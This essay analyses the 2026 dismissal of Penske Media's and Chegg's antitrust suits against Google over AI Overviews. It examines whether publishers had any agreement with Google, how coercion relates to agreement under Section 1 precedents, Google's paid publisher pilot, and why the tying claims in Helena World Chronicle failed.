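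Penske might have had a stronger argument if it had described Google's side of the bargain as a place in the index instead of traffic. Google has a definite rule that a publisher that blocks Googlebot gives up its normal listing. But that rule does not commit Google to listing every publisher that allows Googlebot. A publisher that submits to the rule may still have agreed to something, though whether submission under pressure counts as agreement is a separate question.

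### A price of zero

Mehta also found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a zero price for Google's crawling, according to the subheading of Tobitt (2026), *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*. Acceding to a price means agreeing to it, so this wording fits poorly with a finding that there was no agreement.

They are consistent if publishers gave Google permission without getting a promise in return. A restaurant that feeds a guidebook writer has also accepted a price of zero. It can't bill the writer later or demand diners in return.

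The finding also bears on Penske's claim that Google used its power as a buyer to set the price at zero. Publishers generally let much weaker search engines crawl their sites for free too, which suggests that Google's dominance is not the whole reason for the price. Penske's explanation was that publishers asked for no money because they were getting valuable traffic. That is a plausible motive, but having good reason to expect traffic still does not show that Google committed to sending it.

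The word "voluntarily" is harder to defend, because Mehta's remedies opinion had described publishers as having little choice about being crawled. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if he was now describing how free crawling began rather than publishers' position today. Even then, a publisher that willingly let Google crawl its pages for free to list them did not agree to let Google write answers from them for free. Penske was complaining that Google had extended the zero price to this new use.

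### Whether the bargain had to be formal

The phrase "no formal bargain" comes from the same article, in the trade publication Press Gazette. Tobitt quoted only the words "formal bargain" from Mehta and reported that the judge found no such bargain had ever been made. Press Gazette's headline put "no" inside the quotation marks, so the full phrase is the publication's and not a verified quotation from the judge.

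Other reports also stressed formality. Schwartz wrote that Penske had failed to prove "any formal agreement". Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026) reposted a stronger account from Ars Technica, which reported that Google's implicit agreement with websites was not legally relevant and that antitrust law did not apply because Google "never had a formal arrangement" with Chegg or Penske.

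Section 1 covers informal understandings, so it would be surprising if Google had won because nobody had signed a contract, as these reports could suggest. If the law covered only written agreements, it would be nearly useless, because companies that fix prices rarely put it in writing. The Supreme Court held in *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946) that "no formal agreement is necessary" for an unlawful conspiracy. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), it asked for evidence of a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a conversation between two executives could show.

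Mehta's reasoning, as reported, is consistent with this ordinary rule. He considered whether a course of dealing implied an agreement, which he would have had little reason to do if only a formal contract could count. He looked for communications showing assent, which need not take any particular form. He also accepted Google's argument that it had promised no traffic at all, which is broader than saying it had made no written promise. The word "formal" therefore probably described what publishers and Google had never had, not a requirement that Penske failed to meet.

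If so, Ars Technica's summary is slightly off. Mehta found that the publishers had alleged an expectation but no agreement, not even an implicit one, so there was no implicit agreement for him to disregard.

Whether the law requires a formal contract or just some agreement would matter to the next publisher that sues. Requiring a formal contract would let a monopolist impose any exchange it liked as long as it kept the terms unwritten. If any agreement is enough, a publisher could still plead one by producing, for example, emails in which Google offered it a certain placement in return for content. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) cites reporting that Google has begun a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions connected with its AI products. Those publishers presumably have specific terms they could show a judge,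 although they also have less to complain about because Google pays them.

### Harm to publishers and the role of Congress

Mehta wrote that he did not treat the alleged harms "lightly". Schwartz quoted him as saying he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, or to the "journalists, educators, and other online creators" whose content Google "takes and repurposes" without paying.

This is a strong description of Google's conduct for an opinion in Google's favour, but it is not a finding that AI Overviews caused the publishers' losses. The judge called the harms "alleged" because they could not yet be anything more at this stage. His remarks do show that he did not dismiss the suits on the ground that the losses were trivial.

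The judge suggested that the remedy might lie elsewhere. "That is an issue for Congress [or regulators] to consider," he wrote, as quoted by The A.V. Club. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his view that dealing with the economic damage done by new technology is a matter for legislators, and that antitrust law is no replacement for legislation. He did not say that Congress should act.

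The judge's reluctance is consistent with his refusal to order an opt-out in September 2025, though he refused then because testimony was missing and the opt-out was a poor fit with Google's violation. In the publishers' own cases, he assumed the harm was real but found no agreement to support their main theory. A publisher could reasonably ask what kind of case would succeed.

Mehta appears to have rejected only the antitrust theories the plaintiffs advanced. According to The A.V. Club, he wrote that the companies had not pleaded enough to establish "the particular antitrust violations they alleged". At the August hearing, he had also said that product improvements are not immune from antitrust scrutiny. Singh likewise writes that Mehta did not reject every possible theory of harm. Some coverage described a broader ruling. Bryant reported that Mehta said antitrust laws do not apply to AI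 Overviews of news stories, which goes further than Mehta's quoted words support.

### Leave to amend, appeal and first reactions

Mehta granted Google's motions to dismiss both amended complaints, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to a Reuters report relayed by Abu-Fadel. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) reports that he dismissed the state-law claims without examining their merits. Federal judges often leave such claims to state courts once no federal claims remain.

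It is unclear from press coverage whether Mehta gave the companies leave to amend (permission to file a corrected complaint). Google had asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would prevent that, and Penske had argued that such a dismissal would be improper. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Mehta, held in *Firestone v. Firestone* (1996) that a judge should dismiss with prejudice only if no additional facts consistent with the complaint could cure its defects.

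Penske and Chegg could in principle fix this defect by alleging a specific promise from Google. But they would already know about any promise Google had made to them, and each had amended its complaint once without alleging one. Permission to amend again might therefore have helped little with the reciprocal dealing claims, though it could have helped with theories that do not depend on an agreement.

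The ruling can be appealed, as Abu-Fadel noted. The usual deadline in a private federal case is 30 days after final judgment, which would have been 30 October 2026 if the judgment became final on the day of the ruling. No report of an appeal by either company has surfaced, but this is weak evidence that neither filed one, since an appeal begins with a short docket notice that reporters can easily miss.

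On appeal, the D.C. Circuit would decide for itself whether the complaints stated a claim. Penske could repeat its argument that Mehta should have waited for evidence before deciding the nature of its relationship with Google. Google could answer that evidence was unnecessary because Penske had not described anything Google promised.

Abu-Fadel reports that none of the parties immediately responded to Reuters's requests for comment. Kint, responding for Digital Content Next, dismissed the "legal technicalities and antitrust mumbo jumbo" and said the real problem was that Google was absorbing journalism into its AI products while sending back less traffic and value. Schwartz quotes him complaining that publishers had raised this harm in the government's case, had gone to court themselves when it was not addressed there, and had now lost that route too.

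Kint is right that publishers had failed twice before the same judge. His impatience with technicalities is less persuasive, because the requirement of an agreement helps distinguish unlawful reciprocal dealing from a business relationship that has become less rewarding for one side. According to Rao, The Information, a technology news site, concluded that the ruling left publishers with few options beyond licensing deals with Google. Such a deal would at least contain negotiated terms, but a publisher would have to seek one from a company that already had its content for free.

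## Whether submission under pressure counts as an agreement

In its February brief, Penske Media also made an argument that did not depend on Google having promised publishers traffic. It argued that Google had forced publishers across the industry to agree to its terms, and that this was the "combination" required for Penske's Section 1 claim.

US courts have long accepted that a party can agree under pressure. They have been less willing to find an agreement where one firm announces its terms and others simply comply. Many of the leading cases concern manufacturers that wanted to control retail prices. A manufacturer could lawfully adopt its own policy of not supplying discounters, but for most of the twentieth century a price agreement with its dealers was usually illegal, so courts had to distinguish such policies from agreements.

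### Announcing terms and refusing to deal

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a maker of soap and toiletries that wanted dealers to sell at its chosen prices. Colgate circulated price lists, announced that it would not supply dealers who charged less, gathered reports on discounters and cut them off. According to the indictment, it also asked discounters for promises to comply in future, which they often gave.

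The Supreme Court still ruled for Colgate. It accepted the trial judge's reading that the indictment did not charge any agreement, written or unwritten, that bound dealers to a price. On that reading, a dealer who had bought the soap could legally sell it for whatever he liked, although Colgate might then refuse to sell him any more. The Court said a trader may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell.

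Google's rule that a site loses its normal listing if it blocks Googlebot looks much like Colgate's policy. Some of Colgate's dealers presumably kept their prices up only because they badly needed the soap, but their need did not turn Colgate's policy into an agreement.

However, *Colgate* offers only limited protection. In *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), a drug manufacturer threatened to cut off wholesalers that supplied discount pharmacies. It then persuaded pharmacies to stop advertising discounts, partly by telling each one that others were willing to stop. The Supreme Court found an unlawful combination even though there was no written price contract, because the company had gone beyond announcing a policy and refusing to deal. The *Colgate* opinion also protected a trader's freedom to choose whom to deal with only in the absence of "any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly",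 though that qualification matters more under Section 2.

The sentence most useful to Google is in footnote 9 of *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). Spray-Rite sold farm herbicides at a discount until Monsanto declined to renew its distributorship. Spray-Rite sued, alleging that Monsanto and other distributors had agreed to fix resale prices. In the footnote, the Supreme Court said that a distributor's decision to charge the suggested price does not by itself show an agreement. The plaintiff also needs evidence that the distributor "communicated its acquiescence or agreement" and that the manufacturer had sought it.

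Spray-Rite won, though, and part of its evidence was that a distributor had agreed under threat. Monsanto had told price-cutting distributors that they might not get enough of a new corn herbicide unless they charged the suggested prices. When one distributor refused, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, which told the distributor to comply, and the distributor told Monsanto that it would. Monsanto had distribution contracts, but this understanding on price was unwritten. Under this case, an agreement therefore requires communication, but not a signature or a willing partner.

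The footnote is about distributors that a manufacturer has dropped, so it does not automatically govern websites. But its distinction between complying and telling someone that you will comply fits them well. A site that does not block Googlebot is complying, but it is harder to say whether the site has also told Google that it will comply.

### Agreements made under threat

The language most favourable to Penske comes from *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968). The plaintiffs ran Midas muffler shops under written sales agreements that required them to buy all their mufflers from Midas and resell them at prices Midas set. The lower courts rejected their antitrust claims because the dealers had taken part in the arrangement they were attacking. The Supreme Court reversed, saying each dealer could allege a combination with Midas "as of the day he unwillingly complied" with the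 restrictive agreements.

The Court added that a dealer could instead rely on a combination between Midas and other dealers who had given in for fear of losing their franchises. This is close to Penske's theory of an industry-wide combination of reluctant publishers. But Midas's dealers had signed contracts, so the Court only had to decide whether their reluctance or participation prevented them from suing, not whether they had agreed to anything.

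In *Isaksen v. Vermont Castings* (7th Cir. 1987), a manufacturer threatened to disrupt a dealer's supply to make him stop discounting wood-burning stoves, and he raised his prices. Judge Richard Posner wrote that "an agreement procured by threats is still an agreement" under Section 1. The dealer had not signed a price contract, but he had raised his prices in response to a demand aimed at him.

Two later appeals court decisions dealt with standard contracts. In *Systemcare v. Wang Laboratories* (10th Cir. 1997), a computer manufacturer supplied software support only to customers who also took its hardware maintenance. Systemcare, an independent maintenance firm, said this shut it out. The full court overruled the court's earlier holding that a contract between a seller and its buyer did not by itself count as concerted action in a tying case. It held that such a contract is enough even if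 the seller coerced the buyer into accepting the tie. Wang's customers had contracts for these services, so the court again did not have to infer an agreement from silence.

*Epic v. Apple* (9th Cir. 2023) concerned Apple's standard licence for app developers, which kept rival app stores off the iPhone and required developers to use Apple's payment system for digital purchases inside apps. The trial judge thought these terms fell outside Section 1 because developers could only take them or leave them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because a contract is still a contract even if one side cannot negotiate its terms. Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, lost its federal antitrust claims anyway because it failed to show, as the law requires, that the restrictions did more harm than good.

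Both decisions read the statute sensibly. If reluctance prevented an agreement, a seller could escape Section 1 by applying more pressure, and the customers with the least choice would have the weakest claims. But both cases involved a contract. Apple's developers had accepted a document containing the terms they disliked, whereas a website can appear in Google's search results without opening an account or accepting any document.

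Neither decision bound Mehta, who sits in a different circuit. The Supreme Court's decisions did, and they are consistent with each other. In *Perma Life* and *Monsanto*, the weaker party accepted the terms through a signed contract or a message, and pressure did not cancel that acceptance. In *Colgate*, the Court read the indictment as alleging only a policy that dealers had reason to follow.

### What a publisher communicates by staying open

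Penske Media's best argument is that a publisher can accept terms by its conduct. Google's rule was public, and publishers understood it. The chief executive of People Inc., a magazine publisher quoted in Penske's brief, complained that Google had made its crawler "unblockable" by using it for both search and AI. Publishers could have refused by blocking the crawler, Googlebot, but they kept letting it crawl their sites and kept receiving readers.

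Ordinary contract law sometimes treats taking a benefit while knowing its terms as acceptance of those terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2d Cir. 2004), Verio used an automated program to collect the contact details of people who had just registered website names. Each response from Register.com's database came with terms that restricted the use of the data for marketing. Verio never clicked to accept the terms, but it knew them and returned daily for more data. The Second Circuit held that Verio had probably bound itself by continuing to take the data. Penske could argue that publishers likewise knew Google's terms and took the traffic.

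Google has itself benefited from an argument of this kind. In *Field v. Google* (D. Nev. 2006), a writer sued for copyright infringement because Google offered users stored copies of his web pages. He knew he could prevent this with a simple tag and chose not to use one. The court held that his conduct gave Google an implied licence, which is permission inferred from behaviour. By the same reasoning, a publisher's decision not to block Googlebot should also be able to communicate something to Google.

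The obvious reply is that web pages are open by default, and a site with no robots.txt file is open to every crawler, including those its owner has never heard of. The stove dealer raised his prices when the manufacturer threatened him, so a court could see his response. By contrast, a publisher that did nothing in 2024 might have accepted Google's new terms, or might have objected to them and carried on as usual.

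But many publishers do change the default crawler settings. Singh notes that they can block other AI companies' crawlers without losing search traffic. If a magazine blocks the crawler OpenAI uses to train its models but explicitly allows Googlebot, knowing that Google will also use the pages for AI, it has treated the two companies differently, probably because it wants to stay in Google's index. This is better evidence that the magazine made a decision about Google than an untouched robots.txt file would be.

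Proving that a publisher accepted Google's conditions still doesn't show what Google agreed to do. The licence in *Field* was a one-sided permission, so Google could use it without owing the writer anything. *Verio* is also an imperfect comparison, because the registrar gave Verio data on stated terms, and the dispute was about whether Verio had to obey them. A publisher in Penske's position has to show that Google was part of an exchange.

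Penske could answer that an exchange does not always need a promise about the future. Someone who buys a newspaper at a kiosk trades a coin for a paper, and neither side promises to trade again. Similarly, Google might complete a small exchange each time it copies an article and lists it. Penske would then not have to say how many visits Google owed, which was the worst problem with a promise of traffic.

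Even so, Google and the publisher have to give these things in exchange for each other. A newsagent hands over a paper because the customer pays, whereas Google would list a page with or without a bargain. Mehta had taken this view in March 2026, when he dismissed the suit by the Helena World Chronicle and another newspaper publisher. According to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*, he wrote that news sites make their data available "in the hope" that Google's users will click through to them. He treated the publishers' claim of a "transactional arrangement" as a legal conclusion he did not have to accept.

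Google has the better argument under Section 1 against a publisher that only left its site open. The publisher arguably assented, particularly if it blocked other companies' crawlers, but Google's side of the agreement is missing. Penske Media's brief also gave Mehta little help in going further. It did not cite *Perma Life*, *Systemcare* or *Monsanto*, and it cited *Epic* only for other points, such as that a free product can have a market.

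This outcome is awkward because a firm that can take what it wants by default leaves less evidence of an agreement than one that has to ask, even if its suppliers have no more choice. Apple has to get developers to accept a contract, partly because it licenses its software tools to them, and that contract exposes Apple to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, whereas Google can copy open pages without asking anyone. Under the Act, that problem falls to Section 2.

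### "Not a tenable choice" and "voluntarily acceded"

Press Gazette reported that Mehta found publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a zero price for crawling. Penske could fairly ask how this was voluntary, since Mehta had written a year earlier that blocking Google's crawler was "not a tenable choice". If he meant only how free crawling began, Penske already accepted that, because its complaint was about Google's later use of the pages for AI.

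But Penske's brief also said that publishers now "have no choice but to accede" to Google's use of their content. The ruling uses the same verb but differs on whether publishers had a choice. If Mehta meant "voluntarily" to cover the present use of pages for AI, the word is hard to reconcile with his duty to accept the facts Penske alleged and with his own earlier account of publishers' position.

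He may have been using the word more narrowly. The *Helena* order also said that news sites "voluntarily" make their data available, according to Law360, apparently as opposed to selling it to Google. In this sense, a publisher acts voluntarily if no contract or law compels it to open its site, even if closing it would be ruinous. Google similarly argued in its filings that publishers could always opt out of indexing, Search Engine Journal reported. Robots.txt does let them opt out, but that is little evidence that a business could survive doing so.

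Separating coercion from agreement removes most of the contradiction. Both the stove dealer and a dealer who quietly follows Colgate's price policy to keep his supply act under pressure, but only the stove dealer agreed. A publisher could therefore lack a tenable choice in 2025 and still have no agreement with Google in 2026.

This also means that Mehta's finding of no agreement did not depend on the word "voluntarily." Whether publishers submitted freely or against their will, the Section 1 claim needed an act of assent and something from Google in return. Voluntariness matters to whether Google coerced anyone, which Penske had to show for its particular theory. An appeals court could decide that Mehta was wrong about how freely publishers acted and still uphold his finding that they had no agreement with Google.

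The separation also means that the ruling cannot be defended simply by showing that publishers hated Google's terms and had no say in them. In its brief, Penske Media cited *Viamedia v. Comcast* (7th Cir. 2020), in which Comcast shut two smaller cable companies out of a system they needed unless they hired it to sell their local advertising. They eventually did, and the Seventh Circuit said that their giving in "after much financial pain" did not disprove an illegal tie. That supports Penske on coercion, but the cable companies had actually hired Comcast, and the claims were under Section 2.

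### A newspaper, a film magazine and a recipe site

Three hypothetical publishers illustrate what counts as an agreement. All three depend on Google for readers and have articles in AI Overviews.

The first example is a local newspaper that has never changed its robots.txt file. Googlebot visits every day, and the newspaper gets some readers from search. Its editor dislikes AI Overviews but needs the paper to stay in Google's search results. The newspaper could describe severe pressure, but it could not plausibly plead an agreement on these facts, because Google asked it for nothing directly, it told Google nothing, and Google made no commitment to list its pages. Mehta saw Penske's position as roughly the same.

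Google introduced an opt-out in June 2026. Because the newspaper can now leave AI Overviews, a decision to stay is better evidence that it accepts the use, but worse evidence that Google forced it to accept. How much worse would depend on what the newspaper stood to lose by opting out.

Suppose Google writes to a film magazine, saying that the magazine must allow AI use of its reviews by the end of the month or leave the index. Google says it will continue to list the reviews if the magazine agrees. The magazine replies that it has no alternative and accepts. It could plausibly plead an agreement, because Google sought its assent and received it, as footnote 9 of *Monsanto* requires, and both sides know what they are exchanging. Under *Perma Life*, the magazine's reluctance would not prevent a claim.

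The magazine would have a weaker case if it had read the letter and done nothing. Google would have sought assent, but the magazine's silence might mean only that it was waiting. Its case would be stronger if it had been using "nosnippet" tags to keep its reviews out of AI Overviews and removed them after the letter arrived, because it would have changed its behaviour in response to a specific demand, as the stove dealer did.

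Google's promise in the letter to keep listing the reviews also matters, because if Google had said only that it would remove sites that refused, the letter would look more like Colgate's announcement. The magazine would still have a better case than the newspaper because it accepted, but Google could argue that it remained free to drop the magazine at any time. In reality, Google did not need to send such letters, because its crawler and public rules produced the same result.

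The third publisher is a recipe site that signs a licence under which Google pays to use its recipes in AI answers. This agreement is the easiest to plead because the site can produce the contract. It is also the least like what Penske complained of, because the site supplies its content for money. The contract would not prove the exchange that Penske called unlawful unless Google also made the site's search listing depend on signing.

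Of the three, only the film magazine has both an agreement and the kind of pressure that Penske described. It would still have to prove Google's market power and the other parts of a reciprocal dealing claim, but its claim would not fail for lack of an agreement, as Penske's did.

### Google's payments to publishers in 2026

The roughly 100 publishers in Google's paid pilot are real counterparts to the recipe site. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that figure, based on people familiar with the tests.

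*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the "AI contribution pilot", which runs through Search Console, the dashboard where site owners see how their pages perform in Google Search. Participating publishers get a new panel showing their monthly earnings. Google pays when it judges that a publisher's material has "significantly" contributed to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational version of search) or the Gemini chatbot.

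The payment therefore depends on more than how often an article is used. An article that supplied a minor detail for thousands of answers could earn nothing, while one that supplied the substance of a few could earn money. Publishers see the total but not how it is calculated, and one source described the system to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box". OpenAI's large licensing deals with news companies, by contrast, often paid lump sums.

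Google confirmed that it was running an early test of ways to reward high-quality content, in addition to the traffic and tools it already provides. According to Davies and Guaglione, the pilot has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones and has spread well beyond news. They confirmed that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers but could not confirm The Information's figure of about 100.

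Davies and Guaglione wrote that a publisher can leave the pilot at any time. But a publisher that withdraws its content from AI Overviews may lose the money. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, noted reports that Google had threatened to exclude such publishers from its "pilot AI deals". It is unclear whether those deals were the contribution pilot or separate agreements.

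If a publisher leaves the pilot, it gives up the payments, but Google can presumably keep using its pages for AI Overviews unless the publisher also uses Google's separate opt-out setting. The freedom to leave at any time therefore gives a publisher less bargaining power than it would under a licence that also controlled Google's right to use the content.

The exclusion that Tobitt described could be harmless, since a company that pays for material in AI Overviews has little reason to pay a publisher that withholds it. The condition would be more restrictive if it applied to the whole contribution pilot, which also covers the Gemini chatbot. It would then prevent a publisher from selling its articles for use in Gemini while keeping them out of AI Overviews, where they compete most directly with its own search listing.

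A participating publisher could probably satisfy Section 1's requirement of an agreement, because it has joined a programme with Google, supplies content under it and receives money. Google's discretion over the amount makes the bargain unreliable for the publisher, but Google has at least undertaken to pay for some contributions, and the monthly figure is evidence of that. Penske could show no similar undertaking about traffic. Accepting the money would not by itself prevent a publisher from suing, since the Midas dealers could sue even though they had profited from their franchises. Much would depend on the wording of the contract, including whether the publisher gave up any claims when it joined.

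But an agreement helps a plaintiff only if it contains the restraint the plaintiff is challenging. A contract that exchanges money for AI content does not show that Google traded search traffic for free content. A publisher would need evidence of a further term, for instance that Google would list publishers less prominently if they refused to join. Neither report describes such a term, and publishers' freedom to leave the pilot makes it harder to argue that the contract itself coerces them.

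Penske might be able to rely on Google's contracts with other publishers instead. *Perma Life* allowed a dealer to rely on the agreements of other dealers, and Systemcare sued over contracts between Wang and Wang's customers. In *Helena*, the publishers alleged that Google had commercial agreements with other publishers, but Mehta found no facts to support this, according to Law360. Penske could supply some in a new complaint, such as the number of publishers, the products covered and the way Google pays, but it would still have to explain how those contracts harmed competition and injured Penske. A payment to a recipe site, for example, would not obviously cause *Variety* to lose more readers than it would have lost to AI Overviews anyway.

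The pilot may be more useful to publishers as evidence about price. Google told the court that it did not buy content from publishers, but the pilot's payments make that hard to claim for all publishers now. They also show that Google can produce AI answers while paying for some of the material in them, which supports Penske's argument that the price did not have to be zero. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione suspected that the scheme was a "legal fig leaf". If so, it protects Google imperfectly, because Google can point to a voluntary programme but publishers can compare its payments with receiving nothing.

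## Why the tying claims failed

Tying offered the publishers a possible way around the missing bargain, because a tying claim depends on a condition attached to a sale, and Google did attach a condition to its search listings. But the publishers struggled to identify what Google sold and to whom.

### What makes a tie unlawful

The standard definition of a tie comes from *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), where the Supreme Court described it as an agreement to sell one product on condition that the buyer also takes "a different (or tied) product", or at least does not buy that product elsewhere. Congress had granted the railway millions of acres along its route. When the railway sold or leased this land, it often required the new occupant to use its trains to ship whatever the land produced, unless a competing carrier offered better terms. The land was the tying product and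 rail transport the tied one. The Court held these clauses unlawful. Other carriers could lose the freight because of the railway's advantage in land rather than any advantage in rail transport.

To win a tying claim now, according to Singh in *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews*, a plaintiff must prove that there are two distinct products, that the seller makes the sale of the first conditional on the second, that the seller has appreciable economic power over the first, and that the tie affects more than a trivial amount of commerce in the second.

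*Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984) shows how the elements work. A hospital near New Orleans had given one firm all its anaesthesia work, so a patient who wanted surgery there had to accept that firm's anaesthetist. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist the hospital had turned away, sued. The Supreme Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as two products, even though surgery is of little use without anaesthesia, because patients and surgeons often chose an anaesthetist separately from a hospital. But Hyde lost because about 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals, so this one did not have the power to force an unwanted anaesthetist on anybody.

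Courts disagree about how a plaintiff proves forcing. Madhavi Singh, a researcher at Yale Law School, notes that some infer it from market power, while others ask whether the bundle was the buyer's "only viable economic option". Courts still call tying "per se" illegal, which normally means that the plaintiff need not prove harm to competition. But the plaintiff in a tying case must prove market power, which the usual per se rules do not require. The Seventh Circuit therefore called the tying rule "a most peculiar per se rule", in a passage quoted in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (2025), by Singh and Fiona Scott Morton, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

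### Separate demand and integrated software

Most products are bundles of parts, so courts need a way to tell a tie from an ordinary product. They ask whether enough customers want the second item separately to make selling it separately efficient. Hardly any car buyers want to buy the steering wheel separately, so a carmaker that includes one isn't tying. Under *Jefferson Parish*, the test depends on "the character of the demand", not on how closely the two items work together.

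This test works less well for software. The US government accused Microsoft of tying its Internet Explorer browser to the Windows operating system, and the trial judge held the tie unlawful per se. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind Mehta, sent the claim back. The court reasoned that the test relies on past consumer behavior. When a firm first builds a new function into a product, people are still used to getting that function separately, so a judge may condemn the combination before anyone knows whether customers prefer it. Ties in platform software "may produce efficiencies that courts have not previously encountered". The court therefore wanted the harms weighed against the benefits, but the government dropped the claim.

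The D.C. Circuit suggested that when firms without market power also combine two items, customers probably benefit from the combination. It did not hold that Windows and Internet Explorer were one product, and it upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, partly through how it built the browser into Windows.

In 2025 a federal court in Virginia held that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server, which websites use to manage their advertising space, to its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for that space. The judge applied the per se rule despite *Microsoft*, as Singh and Scott Morton point out. Many of the websites in that case were also publishers, but they were Google's customers for both products. It is much less clear that publishers buy anything from Google in search.

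### *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*

Two newspaper companies took that question to court before Penske did. Helena World Chronicle publishes a 155-year-old Arkansas newspaper and a digital title, and Emmerich Newspapers, based in Mississippi, publishes 25 print papers and 22 websites (Tobitt, 2026, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*). They sued in December 2023, seeking to represent all US online news publishers whose sites Google had indexed since November 2019. Mehta dismissed their case, *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 20 March 2026.

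The publishers clearly depended on Google. For Emmerich, the next largest sources of search traffic were DuckDuckGo at 0.17% and Brave at 0.15%. But Mehta held that the publishers lacked antitrust standing to bring several claims about harm to competition in general search. A private plaintiff must show an injury that comes from reduced competition in the market where it takes part, not just a financial loss caused by an antitrust violation.

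The publishers said they took part in the search market as suppliers of content, but a supplier usually can't sue over a loss of competition in the market it supplies. If an airline unlawfully drove its rivals out of business, the caterers that supplied them would lose orders, but only passengers and the other airlines could sue. Mehta treated the publishers like the caterers because they had lost readers, advertising profits and licence fees as publishers of news, not as search engines or as people searching. He recognised an exception for suppliers whose buyers form a cartel to pay them less, but found that these publishers had described harm further down the chain.

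The publishers also said they were customers who bought search traffic from Google. The first of Mehta's two reasons for rejecting this was that traffic could not be both what publishers bought and the payment they received for their content. This is less of a contradiction than he suggested, because each item in a barter is both a purchase and a payment. When a farmer swaps eggs for milk, the milk is what the farmer buys and also the payment for the eggs.

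Mehta's second reason was stronger. The publishers had not alleged any written or oral agreement to give Google money or articles in exchange for referrals, and they had called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with having struck a bargain. Mehta concluded that publishers "are in no sense purchasers" when they leave their sites open and hope for clicks.

One allegation did involve written terms. To use Google's Publisher Center and Search Console, tools that help sites manage how they appear in search, publishers had to grant Google a perpetual, royalty-free licence to "content submitted". Mehta did not think calling this forced licensing an "overcharge" turned publishers into customers. The terms would also have been of limited use as evidence of the alleged trade because, as quoted in the opinion, they cover material submitted to Google and include no promise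 of traffic.

Other claims depended on a market for online news, in which the publishers said Google had a 66% share. That was the share of a year's visits to 215 websites that went to Google's sites, including YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Reddit was next with 4.5%, then Facebook with 4.2%. Mehta called it "utterly fanciful" to infer a share of the news market from these visits. The count treated someone watching an old music video or searching for Amazon as a reader of news, and it left out people who read the news in newspapers' own apps. The publishers had also conceded that entering the market was "relatively easy", which made monopoly power less plausible whatever Google's true share was. Mehta assumed that an online news market existed, so he did not decide whether the publishers could define one.

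The remaining counts challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind and its search agreement with Apple. The acquisition claims were filed years too late and had other defects, and the Apple claim failed for lack of standing.

### Google as the buyer

The publishers in *Helena* had first identified search traffic as the tying product and "news content for republishing and AI training" as the tied product. Under the usual definition of tying, publishers would have to buy both from Google, but they supplied the news content themselves. "If anything, it is Google who is 'buying'" it, Mehta wrote. The publishers had described an exchange of one thing for another, which, coercive or not, was "simply not a tying arrangement in the way courts have understood it".

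He cited the leading antitrust treatise, by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, on sellers that will supply a customer only if the customer sells them something in return. According to the treatise, courts have treated this demand as hard bargaining and have never applied the per se rule against tying to it. Penske called this arrangement reciprocal dealing, so *Helena* directed publishers towards the theory that later failed in Penske's case for lack of an agreement.

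Mehta did not strictly need to say any of this, because the publishers had given up their original tying claim. In their brief opposing dismissal, they said their lawyers had "inartfully pled" it and that they had meant to allege a tie between Google's search services and AI Overviews. A plaintiff can't amend a complaint in a brief, but Mehta considered the new version anyway. He agreed with Google that AI Overviews were part of Search, noting that the publishers had called them a "search feature".

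Mehta then constructed a third version of the tying claim for them, in which the tied product was the Gemini chatbot. He wrote in a footnote that Gemini "may very well be a separate product", since it competes with ChatGPT and people use it for things they would not use a search engine for. PPC Land overstated the value of this passage when it called it "an instruction manual" for publishers' lawyers, because Mehta rejected the Gemini version too. Publishers did not buy Gemini or its answers. They complained that Google took their articles to build Gemini and that it then drew readers away, so Google was again the one acquiring something from them.

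In another footnote, he doubted that the arrangement would harm competition even if it were a tie. The usual danger in forcing suppliers to sell to one firm is that its rivals can't get what they need. But Google doesn't use up an article by copying it, so Bing and DuckDuckGo could still obtain the same news for their own search engines and AI products.

### Why Penske and Chegg said their cases differed

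MLex's summary of the May 2026 motion for oral argument does not list the differences Penske and Chegg claimed, but their earlier filings suggest several.

Penske's main claim was reciprocal dealing, which the Helena publishers had not pleaded separately. The Columbia Journalism Review identified it as a key argument in both Penske's and Chegg's suits. Mehta wrote that the Helena publishers had described a reciprocal exchange and not a tie, and such an exchange was almost exactly what Penske had pleaded. Penske could reasonably argue that *Helena* failed because the publishers had mislabeled their claim, a mistake Penske had avoided.

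Penske had also prepared a better argument on standing. In February it described publishers as "input providers to Google's search, not horizontal rivals", according to PPC Land. It could also claim an injury in a market where it took part, because it had defined markets for search referral traffic and publishers' content. These arguments bring Penske closer to the exception Mehta recognised for suppliers facing a buyers' cartel, although Google was a single buyer.

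Penske included the tie between Search and AI Overviews in its complaint, whereas the *Helena* publishers raised it only in a brief. Penske also alleged that Google's users were the ones forced to take AI Overviews. This avoided the objection that publishers don't buy AI Overviews, but not the objection that Search and AI Overviews were one product. Penske had amended its complaint before the *Helena* ruling, so it could not have added facts in response to Mehta's reasoning.

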